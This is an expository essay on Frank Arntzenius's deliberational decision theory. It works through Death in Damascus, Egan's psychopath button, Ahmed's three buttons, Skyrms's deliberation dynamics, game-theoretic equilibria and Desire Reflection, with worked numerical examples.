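# Arntzenius's "No Regrets": deliberational decision theory and Death in Damascus

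## Death in Damascus and why causal decision theory is unstable there

Deliberational decision theory is a theory of rational choice for people who learn something about their situation from their own decisions. Frank Arntzenius (2007) proposed it in *No Regrets* as a repair to causal decision theory, one of the two main accounts of how to choose rationally when outcomes are uncertain. Causal decision theory works well in most cases, but it has difficulty with a small family of problems in which deciding on any option gives the chooser reason to prefer another. The best known of these is Death in Damascus, a story about a man who tries to escape Death.

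A person's credence in a proposition, written Cr, is how strongly she believes it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Cr(X | Y) is her credence in X on the supposition that Y is true. Utility, written U, is how much she wants an outcome. Decision theorists value an act by weighting the utility of each possible outcome by a credence and adding up the results, but they disagree about which credence to use.

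### Newcomb's problem and the two theories

The disagreement is easiest to see in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in a 1969 article. In Arntzenius's version, Mary can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. Before she chooses, a predictor puts $10 in box A if he predicts that she will take only A, and leaves it empty if he predicts that she will take both. Mary thinks the predictor is 90% reliable whichever option she chooses, and she cares only about the money.

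Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Its formula uses credences in outcomes conditional on the act:

EU(act) = Σ Cr(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Under EDT, taking A alone is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 to Mary, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2, so she should leave the extra dollar.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best results. Mary's choice does nothing to the contents of box A, which the predictor settled before she arrived. Arntzenius adopts David Lewis's way of making this precise. List the possible causal situations, written K, each of them a full account, outside the agent's control, of how outcomes depend on her acts. Work out what each act is worth in each situation, then average those values by her credences in the situations.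 The result is the act's causal utility (CU):

EU<sub>K</sub>(act) = Σ Cr(outcome | act and K) × U(outcome)

CU(act) = Σ Cr(K) × EU<sub>K</sub>(act)

The credence in K is unconditional, so the agent uses the same credence for every act she compares. In Mary's case there are two causal situations. If box A is empty, taking both boxes gets her $1 and taking only A gets her nothing. If box A holds $10, taking both gets her $11 and taking only A gets her $10. Taking both gets her a dollar more in each situation, so it has the higher causal utility however she divides her credence between the two.

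Mary's answer also remains the best one after she decides on it. Suppose she decides to take both boxes and, knowing how good the predictor is, becomes 90% confident that box A is empty. Taking both is now worth 2 to her and taking A alone is worth 1, so the bad news gives her no reason to change her mind. Philosophers call an act ratifiable if it still has the highest causal utility once the agent supposes that she has decided on it. Taking both boxes is ratifiable, but taking A alone is not, because if Mary had decided on it, she would value it at 9 and taking both at 10.

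### The man who met Death

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978), one of the papers that introduced CDT, includes a story from Somerset Maugham. A man runs into Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him to expect a visit tomorrow. The man buys a camel and flees overnight to Aleppo. Death knocks at his door there the next day and explains that the meeting in Damascus was a surprise because their appointment was for Aleppo.

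Gibbard and Harper then turn the story into a decision problem by adding that Death works from an appointment book, drawn up weeks ahead from very reliable predictions of where people will be. The man dies if the book lists the city he is in and lives if it lists the other one. He knows all this, so he would treat being in either city as strong evidence that the book lists that city.

Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the book be right 90% of the time, whichever city he picks.

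| | Damascus is in the book | Aleppo is in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

The two columns are the causal situations, since nothing he does tonight rewrites the book. Say he begins with a credence of 0.6 that the book has him in Damascus. Aleppo is then worth 6 and Damascus 4, so he decides on Aleppo. But now that he is sure of going there, his credence that Aleppo is in the book should be 0.9, and he has to do the sum again:

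CU(Aleppo) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1

CU(Damascus) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

So he should stay in Damascus. But if he becomes sure that he will stay, the values swap, with Damascus worth 1 and Aleppo 9, and he should go to Aleppo. Neither act is ratifiable. This is decision instability, which means that deciding on any available act makes another look better.

Mary also faced a predictor, but this instability did not arise for her because one of her options was better in every causal situation. A shift in her credences could change how much she expected to win, but not what she ought to do. The man in Damascus has no such option, since his best act depends on what is in the book, and his only new evidence about the book is his own decision.

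The instability remains when the payoffs are uneven. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, points out that one can add an incentive against travel. If the ride lowers his utility by 1, a man sure of going to Aleppo values Aleppo at 0 and Damascus at 9, and a man sure of staying values Damascus at 1 and Aleppo at 8, so in both cases he still prefers the city he expects not to be in.

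EDT does not produce this instability. It assigns each city a value of 1 whatever the man currently expects to do, because his credences conditional on each act stay fixed as his confidence in the acts changes. Arntzenius adds that EDT avoids the instability only as long as these conditional credences stay fixed during deliberation. If they can change, a follower of EDT may also regret a decision as soon as she has made it.

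### Psycho Johnny

Arntzenius works with a case he calls Psycho Johnny, which he took from Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005; final version 2007). He never discusses Death in Damascus by name, but he cites Gibbard and Harper in a footnote as a source of similar examples.

Johnny has a button in front of him that will kill all psychopaths. He would like them dead, but he very much does not want to die himself. Pushing is worth −100 to him if he is a psychopath and 10 if he is not. Not pushing is worth 0 in both cases. He thinks it very unlikely that he is a psychopath, with a credence of 0.01. He also thinks that pushing the button is just what a psychopath would do: his credence that he is one is 0.9 given that he pushes, and 0 given that he does not. Pushing would not turn him into a psychopath, so his being one or not is the causal situation, and before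 he has decided anything the sum is

CU(push) = 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

against 0 for leaving the button alone. Johnny, a good causal decision theorist, decides to push. He has not yet moved his hand, but he is sure that he will, so his credence that he is a psychopath goes up to 0.9:

CU(push) = 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89

(The paper prints −80, which is an arithmetic error.) Not pushing is still worth 0, so Johnny now wishes he had decided not to push. If he switches and becomes sure that he will not push, he can also be sure that he is not a psychopath, and pushing would then be worth 10. He is in the same position as the man in Damascus, except that his payoffs are asymmetric.

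Johnny's initial credences are odd. To be consistent, he must have a credence of about 0.011 that he will push, since 0.011 times 0.9 gives roughly the 0.01 he assigns to being a psychopath. So he is nearly certain that he will not do what he calculates to be best. Wolfgang Schwarz (2021), in *CDT for reflective agents*, remarks that a follower of CDT could apparently be in this position only if she believed herself irrational, and that it is not obvious how the norms of ideal rationality apply to somebody who believes that.

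### Egan's case against pushing

Egan had himself come to accept CDT because of examples like the Smoking Lesion. In that example, Susan knows that smoking is correlated with lung cancer only because a single underlying condition tends to cause both. Quitting would be evidence of better health but would not improve her health, so she should smoke if she enjoys it. CDT gives this answer because it evaluates both options using the same unconditional credences, while EDT implies that she should quit.

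Egan objects that the same device gives the wrong answer in the psychopath button case. His Paul, like Johnny, is confident that he is not a psychopath and equally confident that only a psychopath would press the button. CDT recommends pressing because it evaluates the options using Paul's present credences, but Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational. He argues that when a person has two options, it is irrational to take the one she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome, though he allows exceptions where an unlikely good outcome is good enough to be worth the risk. He concludes that CDT is false. He also rejects EDT, and admits that he has no third theory to offer.

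Much here rests on intuition. Egan asks his readers to forget their theories, imagine themselves in Paul's place and see whether they would press the button. He concedes that some people feel no clear irrationality in a companion case, the Murder Lesion, where a woman considers shooting a rival while knowing that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. But he reports that nearly everybody agrees about the button, and he needs only one counterexample. Arntzenius, however, says that he has no strong intuitions about Johnny, and he can see a causal decision theorist pushing the button because pushing is only a symptom. He objects instead that Johnny can foresee his regret, which violates what Arntzenius calls Piaf's maxim, the rule that a rational person cannot foresee that she will regret her decisions.

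Armendt has a plausible account of where Egan's intuition comes from. We begin with Paul's opening beliefs, on which pressing looks good. We then notice that a man who is about to press is probably a psychopath, so pressing looks terrible. We stop there, but one more step would take us to a man who is about to refrain, who is therefore probably not a psychopath, and for whom pressing looks good again. The example gives us no reason to stop at the second step. Armendt adds that CDT never favours pressing for a man who already expects to press, because refraining has the higher causal utility given that man's credences. He says Egan takes a verdict that was correct for one set of beliefs and criticizes CDT for it after the beliefs have changed.

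Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, treats Egan's examples as asymmetric versions of Death in Damascus and makes a related point with blackjack. A player who has not yet looked at her face-down card can calculate whether to ask for another. Her calculation may be correct, but she would be foolish to act on it when she could look at the card first without penalty. Johnny's calculation of 8.9 similarly leaves out the fact that he now favours pushing, which he can also learn without penalty.

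This seems right. Nobody would say that CDT recommends going to Aleppo merely because the man happened to start with a credence of 0.6 in Damascus, and it is no fairer to say that it recommends pushing. So Egan has not shown that CDT recommends that Johnny kill himself. But neither Armendt's diagnosis nor Joyce's example of the blackjack player yet establishes what Johnny should do.

### Ahmed's three buttons

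Arif Ahmed (2010) objects to Egan in *Smokers and psychos*, arguing that if the familiar Newcomb cases do not refute CDT, then Egan's cases do not refute it either. On his view, anyone who takes both boxes should also push the button, whatever their intuitions. Ahmed himself opposes CDT and defends EDT in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, where he supports this claim with an argument about three buttonlike choices. Weirich (2015), in a review of the book, and Schwarz both set out the argument.

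Button A is the one from Egan's case. It kills all psychopaths, and pushing it is evidence of being one. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pushing it isn't evidence of anything and incurs a small fee. In Schwarz's numbers, death is now worth −90.

| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Push A | −90 | 10 |
| Push B | −91 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Someone who is confident that she is not a psychopath can either push button B or do nothing. Everyone can agree that she should push B, which is worth 8 if her credence that she is a psychopath is 0.01. If she must instead push either A or B, she faces Newcomb's problem again. A is better by 1 whether or not she is a psychopath, so anyone who would take both boxes should push A. But if A is better than B, and B is better than nothing, then A is better than nothing. The choice between A and nothing is the one Egan described,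 so a causal decision theorist who refuses to push A there has cyclic preferences.

Schwarz replies that the argument wrongly assumes button A has the same value in every choice. Under CDT, an act's value depends on the agent's credences about her situation, which depend on what she expects to do, which in turn depends on her options. If she must choose between A and B, following CDT makes her confident that she will push A. In Schwarz's version only a psychopath would push A, so she also becomes confident that she is a psychopath. A is then worth about −90 to her, but B is worth −91. If she can instead choose between A and doing nothing, she cannot become confident that she will push A, because doing nothing would then look better by 90. On Schwarz's account she ends up undecided, with A worth 0. Her preferences for A over B and for B over nothing therefore rest on different beliefs, so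 transitivity does not require her to prefer A to nothing. Weirich gives a similar but more general reply, that preferences have to be transitive only while the grounds for them stay the same.

Is this special pleading on behalf of CDT? It would be if the values moved only when Ahmed's argument required them to stand still. But pushing was worth 8.9 to Johnny at one moment and −89 at the next, with no change at all in his options. Anyone who accepts those two figures has already given up the idea that the button has a fixed value. What Ahmed's argument does establish is narrower. If the agent had to act on the beliefs she came in with, at a credence of 0.01 throughout, then A would be worth 9, B would be worth 8 and doing nothing 0, and she could not consistently take both boxes and refuse to push. (Schwarz also finds the forced choice a strange one. The psychopaths die whichever button she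 pushes, so only her reluctance to pay the fee could mark her out as a psychopath, and to make sense of that we have to imagine that psychopaths tend to be followers of CDT.)

Harold Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, accepts Ahmed's link between the boxes and the button, and argues that because pushing is irrational, taking both boxes is too. His argument needs a further choice in which A, B and doing nothing are all available. He maintains that since B beats doing nothing when those are the only options, adding A cannot reverse their order. Schwarz holds that in the three-way choice the agent should be 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to push A, which makes her credence that she is a psychopath 0.1. Button B is then worth 0.1 × (−91) + 0.9 × 9 = −1, while doing nothing is worth 0, so the order does reverse. Noonan partly anticipates this. He concedes in a footnote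 that an agent who was persuaded she would push A would have to rank doing nothing above B, but he insists that her old argument for preferring B is still available to her. It is hard to see how, since that argument depended on her being almost sure that she was not a psychopath.

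## How deliberation reaches an equilibrium

The man in Damascus goes back and forth because, after each calculation, he becomes certain that he will do whatever it favors. In Arntzenius's account, when Aleppo looks better, he becomes only somewhat more confident that he will go there, revises his estimate of which city is in Death's appointment book, and calculates again. He stops when another calculation would not change his confidence about what he will do.

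Arntzenius describes the constructive part of his paper as little more than an exposition of work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, chiefly the 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*.

### Skyrms's loop

Skyrms represents a person who is still making up her mind by her credences about what she will end up doing. She begins each round by computing the causal utility of every act. She then averages these values, weighting each by her credence that she will do the act. Skyrms calls this average the status quo:

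SQ = Σ Cr(act) × CU(act)

The deliberator raises her credence in acts that are worth more than the status quo and lowers her credence in the others. Because her acts are evidence about her causal situation, she also adjusts her credences about which situation she is in. She then repeats the process with her new credences.

Skyrms explains why the agent doesn't simply do whatever looks best after the first round (Pacuit 2012, *Models of Strategic Reasoning*). If she thinks that more deliberation might produce information that would change her decision, and she loses nothing by deliberating, it would be incoherent of her to stop. Skyrms supports this with generalizations of I. J. Good's theorem that a person who loses nothing by learning something before choosing will judge it best to learn it. Joyce, who uses Skyrms's model in his own defence of CDT, illustrates the same idea with a blackjack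 player.

The loop needs a rule for how far the credences should move in each round. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, concentrates on a simple one that Skyrms took from evolutionary game theory:

new Cr(act) = Cr(act) × CU(act) / SQ

If an act is worth 10% more than the status quo, her credence in it goes up by 10%. The rule only makes sense on a utility scale that has no negative values, but one can always add a constant to every utility to get such a scale. For the causal situations, the natural method is to hold fixed her credences conditional on each act:

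new Cr(K) = Σ new Cr(act) × Cr(K | act)

In Death in Damascus, suppose survival is worth 10, Death's appointment book is right 90% of the time, and the man starts with a credence of 0.8 that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book says Aleppo is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Going to Aleppo is therefore worth 2.6 to him and going to Damascus 7.4, so the status quo is worth 0.8 × 2.6 + 0.2 × 7.4 = 3.56. His credence that he will go to Aleppo drops to 0.8 × 2.6 / 3.56, or about 0.584. The next rounds go as follows.

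| Round | Cr(go to Aleppo) | Cr(Aleppo is in the book) | CU(Aleppo) | CU(Damascus) | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | 0.74 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 3.56 |
| 1 | 0.584 | 0.567 | 4.33 | 5.67 | 4.89 |
| 2 | 0.517 | 0.514 | 4.86 | 5.14 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 4.97 | 5.03 | 5.00 |

By now each round closes about four fifths of the remaining distance to 0.5. At 0.5 both cities are worth 5, so neither is better than the status quo and he has no reason to change his credences. This is a deliberational equilibrium, a set of credences about acts and situations that further deliberation would not change. He would also reach 0.5 from a low starting credence. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, had already applied Skyrms's method to this story with a nearly perfect predictor, and he also found that the man gets stuck at 0.5.

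The man still thinks the book is right nine times in ten, so his credence that he will survive is only 0.1. The value of 5 does not reflect this forecast, because causal utility leaves out the evidence his choice gives about the book's prediction. Each city's causal utility depends instead on his present credence about the book, which is now evenly divided.

If the journey costs him 1, the equilibrium moves. Let *a* be his credence that he will go. Then

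CU(Aleppo) = 8 − 8*a*

CU(Damascus) = 1 + 8*a*

and the two are equal when *a* = 7/16, or 0.4375. At that point his credence that the book has him in Damascus is 0.55. Aleppo offers slightly better odds of survival, which exactly make up for the price of the ride, and each city is worth 4.5. So a small cost makes him a little less inclined to travel but leaves him undecided. Only if the cost reached 8 could he settle on staying. (Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, uses the same payoffs with a predictor who is 99% reliable and gives the equilibrium as 0.474, but those figures actually yield 0.449.)

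### Johnny's equilibrium

Psycho Johnny's payoffs are much more lopsided. Let *p* be his credence that he will push the button. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 0.9*p*, which gives

CU(push) = 0.9*p* × (−100) + (1 − 0.9*p*) × 10 = 10 − 99*p*

Not pushing is worth 0, so he is indifferent when *p* = 10/99, about 0.101. At that point his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 × 10/99 = 1/11, about 0.091.

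Arntzenius gives Johnny's credences as 10/110 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psychopath. These figures cannot be right, because when the second credence is 9/110, pushing still has an expected utility of 1 and Johnny should become more inclined to do it. The correct credence for his being a psychopath is 10/110, so Arntzenius may have attached that figure to the wrong proposition. The error does not affect the argument.

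Johnny approaches equilibrium so slowly that, with 100 added to all his utilities so the rule applies, his credence that he will push rises only from about 0.011 to about 0.012 in the first round. It keeps rising as long as pushing looks better than not pushing, and stops near 0.101 because of the growing evidence that he is a psychopath. Arntzenius calls a person's credences in her acts at the end of deliberation a mixed decision. Johnny's mixed decision includes a credence of about 0.1 that he will push, which does not mean he has arranged for a 10% chance of pushing.

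### The definition, and what it rules out

In its general form, deliberational decision theory requires a rational person's credences to be in equilibrium at the end of her deliberation, meaning that her own rules for changing them would leave them as they are. Arntzenius advocates deliberational causal decision theory, which places two further conditions on her update rule:

1. It increases the credence only of acts whose causal utility is greater than the status quo.
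2. It raises the sum of the credences of all acts whose causal utility is greater than the status quo.

He also defines an evidential version, which uses evidential utility instead of causal utility. Both versions leave some freedom in how she adjusts her credences about situations. Holding the conditional credences fixed is the natural way, but he requires only a well-defined method that doesn't change the credences she has just assigned to her acts.

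In equilibrium, no act has a higher causal utility than the status quo, because if one did, Skyrms's second condition would force a change. The status quo is the average of the acts' causal utilities, weighted by her credences, so if no act is above it, no act she gives any credence to can be below it. Those acts must therefore all have the same causal utility, and no other act can have a higher one. Pacuit states the general result that all rules meeting Skyrms's two conditions have the same equilibria and differ only in how they reach them.

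The multiplication rule, however, does not quite meet the conditions. Suppose the trip to Aleppo is free and a man is already certain that he will go. Aleppo is worth 1 to him, so the status quo is also worth 1. The rule gives him a new credence of 1 × 1 / 1 = 1 in going, and his credence in staying remains 0 because any multiple of 0 is 0. He would stay certain of going even though Damascus was worth 9, which is the kind of regret Arntzenius wants to exclude. Under the second condition, his credence in staying has to rise above 0 because Damascus is worth more than the status quo, so certainty of an unratifiable act is never an equilibrium.

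Skyrms's other main rule handles this case properly. It comes from a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Call the amount by which an act exceeds the status quo its excess, and let the excess be zero if the act falls short. Then

new Cr(act) = (*k* × Cr(act) + excess) / (*k* + sum of all excesses)

where a larger *k* makes for a more cautious deliberator. With *k* = 10, the man who was certain of Aleppo drops to 10/18, or about 0.556, in a single round. Pacuit records a worry about this, that somebody who is absolutely sure what she will do has no need to deliberate. It is also hard to see the change as ordinary learning, since conditionalizing on evidence never lifts a credence from zero. But this worry is about how people come to have their credences. Arntzenius is interested in which credences a rational person may end up with, and certainty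 about Aleppo is not among them.

The result in Newcomb's problem is the same as before. As long as Mary gives any credence to taking only box A, taking both boxes is worth more than the status quo, so her deliberation reaches equilibrium only when she is certain she will take both.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

A theory that requires equilibrium would face a difficulty if some decision problems had none. With two acts, a graph of the man's new credence in going to Aleppo against his old one shows why there should be an equilibrium. The curve starts above 0 at the left, because if he was certain of staying, he must become less certain. It ends below 1 at the right, because if he was certain of going, he must become less certain of that. An unbroken curve between these points must cross the diagonal, where his new credence equals his old one.

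For larger problems, Arntzenius uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If there are finitely many acts and situations, the possible credences form a finite-dimensional space that is convex (the straight line between any two points lies inside it) and compact (closed and bounded). By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from such a space to itself maps at least one point to itself. An update rule is a map of this kind, and a point it maps to itself is an equilibrium.

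The proof requires the rule to be continuous, meaning that a small change in its input credences produces only a small change in its output credences. Arntzenius considers this a very mild requirement, but he admits in a footnote that it excludes certain predictors. For example, a predictor might pay a large sum to anyone whose final credences in her acts are not all 1 or 0, and nothing to anyone who is certain what she will do. The payment would then drop abruptly to nothing when a credence rose from 0.999 to 1, so the theorem would not apply.

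A simpler example shows how such a jump can remove every equilibrium. A machine pays for act X if the agent's credence in X is below one half, and for act Y if it is one half or more. When her credence is below one half, X looks better and the credence rises. At one half or above, Y looks better and it falls, so it never settles. Arntzenius accepts predictors that respond continuously to credences, but replies that the laws of our world are very plausibly continuous, in which case nobody could build one that responds in jumps. This reply seems adequate for the machine, because if its payments changed smoothly, however steeply, X and Y would be worth the same at some credence near one half.

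Arntzenius uses the loop to establish that equilibria exist, then gives it up. He finds it awkward to imagine an ideally rational person working her way through a series of mistaken credences, since she should not have had them in the first place. So he requires her to be in equilibrium at all times, and he calls the dynamical story a crutch for seeing that an equilibrium always exists. He concedes that there must still be facts about which update rules she ought to have, even if she never uses them, because an equilibrium is by definition a state that those rules would not change. This concession makes little difference to his view, since all rules that satisfy his two conditions have the same equilibria.

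With this change, the final version of the theory also implies that no ideally rational person could have started with Johnny's odd credences.

### More than one equilibrium

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but there may be several. Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* describes a case with three cities. The god Dionysos has predicted where you will go. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will be waiting in that city to draw you into a somewhat unpleasant orgy. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas that kills everybody in the other two cities. Another god will torture you if you go to Homs, whatever Dionysos predicted.

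| | Aleppo predicted | Damascus predicted | Homs predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Go to Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Skyrms values a mixed decision at the average causal utility of its acts. (Schwarz himself rejects this averaging where a predictor can foresee how a state of indecision will end.) On Skyrms's view, if Dionysos predicts acts perfectly, an even split between Aleppo and Damascus is an equilibrium, because each of those cities is worth −0.5 and Homs is worth −10. Certainty of going to Homs is also an equilibrium, because the gas is then sure to come, which makes Homs worth −20 and the other cities −25.

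The loop could end in either, depending on where it starts. If your credence in Homs is *h* and you divide the rest evenly, Aleppo and Damascus are each worth −0.5 − 24.5*h* and Homs is worth −10 − 10*h*. These are equal when *h* is about 0.655. With less credence than that in Homs you would drift away from it, and with more you would talk yourself into going. (At exactly 0.655 you would be in a third equilibrium, worth about −16.6, but the slightest change would dislodge you.)

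Arntzenius thinks it would be "a bit unfortunate" for an ideally rational person to end up in an equilibrium with lower utility than another. He therefore also requires that she always be in an equilibrium with at least as much utility as any other. In the three-city case, she must be evenly divided between Aleppo and Damascus.

An older example of Skyrms's makes the result even more attractive. In Harper's 1986 account, a very good predictor has put money under three shells, and you may take what is under one of them. If he predicted the first shell, he put ten cents under it and nothing elsewhere. If he predicted the second, there is $10 under it and $100 under the third. If he predicted the third, there is $20 under it and $200 under the second. Only the first shell is ratifiable, so someone who had to choose a ratifiable act would choose ten cents. There is also an equilibrium with credence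 2/3 in the second shell and 1/3 in the third, where each of those shells is worth about $73. The loop leads to this equilibrium unless you begin almost certain of the first shell, and the rider requires it wherever you begin.

But the rider fits uneasily with CDT. Someone who is certain that she will go to Homs believes that the gas is coming there, and so believes that neither of the other cities would be better. The even split has a higher value only because a person in that state believes that Dionysos made a different prediction, and she cannot influence what he predicted. Schwarz points out that she could defend going to Homs much as causal decision theorists defend taking both boxes. She could say that she wishes Dionysos had thought her irrational, since she would then have had better options, but that his preparations are already made. Schwarz is unsure whether to accept this defence.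 Arntzenius doesn't answer it, and preferring the equilibrium that brings better news looks more like EDT than like CDT, which he set out to repair.

### From deliberation to Nash equilibrium

Arntzenius also likes equilibria because they connect the theory of individual choice with game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of mixed decisions, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only her own. Game theorists standardly hold that rational players will play their parts in a Nash equilibrium. Arntzenius, again following Skyrms, tries to derive this claim by letting each player treat the others' acts like any other facts she is uncertain of.

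That is not enough by itself, as a small game that Pacuit uses can show. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first and Bob's second.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays up | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays down | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Up and left form a Nash equilibrium, and so do down and right. Ann does better in the first and Bob in the second. If each aims for the equilibrium that gives them more utility, as the rider seems to recommend, Ann plays up, Bob plays right, and they both get nothing. Arntzenius calls this the coordination problem.

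Skyrms proved that, under some strong assumptions, the deliberational equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. He assumes that all players are deliberational decision theorists who start with the same credences about what everyone will do, and that these credences treat the players' acts as independent of one another. Each player also knows the others' update rules and uses them to revise her credences about the others' acts, in effect by doing their calculations herself. When the players' credences stop changing, they all have the same credences about what each player will do. Every act that gets any credence is then one of that player's best replies to what they all expect of the others, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

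The shared starting point then determines which equilibrium Ann and Bob reach. Suppose both start with credence 0.2 that she will play up and 0.4 that he will play left. Using Nash's rule with *k* = 10, Pacuit calculates that after one round these credences become about 0.213 and 0.379. Up is better for Ann when her credence that Bob will play left is above one third, so the credence that she will play up rises at first. Within a few rounds, the credence that he will play left falls below one third, the credence in up starts to fall too, and they end up playing down and right.

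Since the players regard their acts as independent, it makes no difference whether they follow the causal or the evidential version of the theory. The result depends on that independence, so it does not cover Death in Damascus, where the man's choice is strong evidence about the book. Harper's 1986 article treats the story as a game in which Death wins whatever the man loses, with payoffs of −100 for dying and 0 for escaping, plus a bonus of 5 for staying in Damascus. He gives one half both as the solution of the game and as the point where the loop stops. One half is correct for the game, because an even split leaves Death nothing to gain by favouring either city. But the loop stops where the man is indifferent, which is at a credence of about 0.525 in staying, given these payoffs and a nearly perfect predictor.

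The result also depends heavily on the assumption of shared starting credences. Harper describes a game in which a player can take a safe option worth 0.6 or choose between two riskier ones, whose value depends on her opponent. If both players begin with even credences, the multiplication rule leads her to the safe option. Another equilibrium would give her 1, and Harper argues that it is the only one rational players would reach. For the theory to yield that equilibrium, there must be some reason to reject even credences as a starting point. Harper thinks that finding one would require reasoning about the game to decide what to expect of the other player, as classical game theorists do but Skyrms's deliberators do not.

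## Whether foreseen regret makes a choice irrational

Arntzenius wants deliberation to end in equilibrium because of Piaf's maxim, his rule against foreseeable regret, named after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien". The man in Damascus and Psycho Johnny cannot obey it by deciding firmly, since each would then wish he had decided the other way. Before stating the maxim, Arntzenius introduces a more precise principle about desires, which he also uses against EDT.

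### Desire Reflection

He models the principle on one that Bas van Fraassen proposed for beliefs. On van Fraassen's principle, which Arntzenius calls Belief Reflection, your credence in a proposition should equal the credence you expect to have in it later. If you are sure that tomorrow's forecast will make you more confident of rain, you should be more confident already. Desire Reflection is the same requirement for desirability, written Des:

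Des<sub>now</sub>(X) = E<sub>now</sub>(Des<sub>later</sub>(X))

E is an expectation, the average of the possible later values weighted by your present credences. The principle allows your tastes to change, so you can like bananas today and know that you will prefer oranges tomorrow. But it rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that lunch.

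Arntzenius first supports this with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone poorer and otherwise back where she started. A merchant outside your door will give you orange juice in two days unless you change the order. Today you would pay 10 cents to have coffee that day instead, but you know that tomorrow you will think the juice worth 10 cents more than the coffee. The merchant can therefore charge you 10 cents today to switch and 10 cents tomorrow to switch back. Arntzenius acknowledges that you might wisely refuse to make the first payment because you can foresee the second. He still finds such foreseeable reversals deeply worrying, much as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is worrying even if no merchant ever exploits it. Ahmed also objects to the money pump, but as Schwarz points out, Arntzenius presents it only tentatively and his theory does not depend on it.

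Arntzenius needs only a weaker principle anyway. Weak Desire Reflection is the rule that merely learning evidence should not bring about a violation of Desire Reflection. Suppose a friend starts with the same credences and utilities as you and then learns something more. He may tell you what to do but not what he has learned. Arntzenius argues that you should take the friend's advice, and that a future self who differs from you only in having more evidence deserves the same trust.

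### Mary sees the boxes

Arntzenius changes Newcomb's problem slightly to test EDT against the weak principle. Mary types her choice into a computer, and an hour later the game-master reads it and pays her. During that hour she sees what is in the boxes, though by then she doesn't completely trust her memory of what she typed. If box A is empty, having taken both boxes is worth 1 to her and having taken only A is worth 0. If box A holds $10, the values are 11 and 10.

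Suppose she starts out evenly divided between her two options, so that her credence that box A holds $10 is 0.5. EDT then gives these values:

| | Before she looks | If A is empty | If A holds $10 | Expected later value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take only A | 9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Take both | 2 | 1 | 11 | 6 |

She prefers to take only A, but she is certain that in an hour she will prefer to have taken both. The first column uses her credences conditional on each act, which make a full box A 90% likely if she takes only A and 10% likely if she takes both. The last column uses her unconditional credence of 0.5 in both rows. Belief Reflection ensures that her unconditional credences will stay the same on average, but it does not ensure this for her conditional credences.

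CDT uses only unconditional credences in the causal situations. It therefore values the two acts at 5 and 6 from the start, and seeing the boxes makes no expected difference. The general proof is short. If an act and a causal situation together determine the outcome, evidence cannot change what the act is worth in that situation. It can only change the credences in the situations, and Belief Reflection fixes their expected later values:

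E(later CU(act)) = Σ E(later Cr(K)) × EU<sub>K</sub>(act) = Σ Cr(K) × EU<sub>K</sub>(act) = CU(act)

If the world involves real chance, an act and a situation may determine only the probability of each outcome, so learning how a chance process turned out could change an act's value within a situation. Arntzenius shows that CDT still satisfies the weak principle for evidence about the state of the world before the act, provided that this evidence does not change the chances once the act and the situation are given.

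### A lottery ticket

In a 2008 blog post, *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz argues that a perfectly sensible person can violate the weak principle. In his example, Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. With a ticket, she has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Without one, she still has a 0.0001 chance of winning it because of an administrative error. The expected value of buying is $499 and that of not buying is 10 cents, so she should obviously buy.

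Some time later Mary has forgotten whether she bought a ticket, and she learns whether she won. If she won, the news that she hadn't bought a ticket would be worth $1,000 and the news that she had would be worth $999. If she lost, the values would be $0 and −$1. Either way she will hope she saved the dollar, and she could have known this before she bought the ticket. Schwarz finds no mistake in her attitudes and rejects Arntzenius's principle. He accepts a different one, closer to van Fraassen's original: the desirability of an act, on the supposition that you will later value it at *x*, should be *x*. Mary satisfies this principle, because she will later value not buying at $1,000 only if she has won, and winning without a ticket is worth $1,000.

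CDT can handle the lottery if the causal situations include whether the ticket would win. Mary was confident that she would buy one, so if she learns of a win, she can be almost certain that the ticket was a winner, and buying it still looks like the better act. If the situations fix only the chances, the result of the draw reverses her preference under CDT as well. Arntzenius avoids this problem by restricting the evidence to matters settled before the act, which excludes the draw because it comes after the purchase. The contents of the boxes are settled before Mary types anything, so the restriction does not affect his case against EDT.

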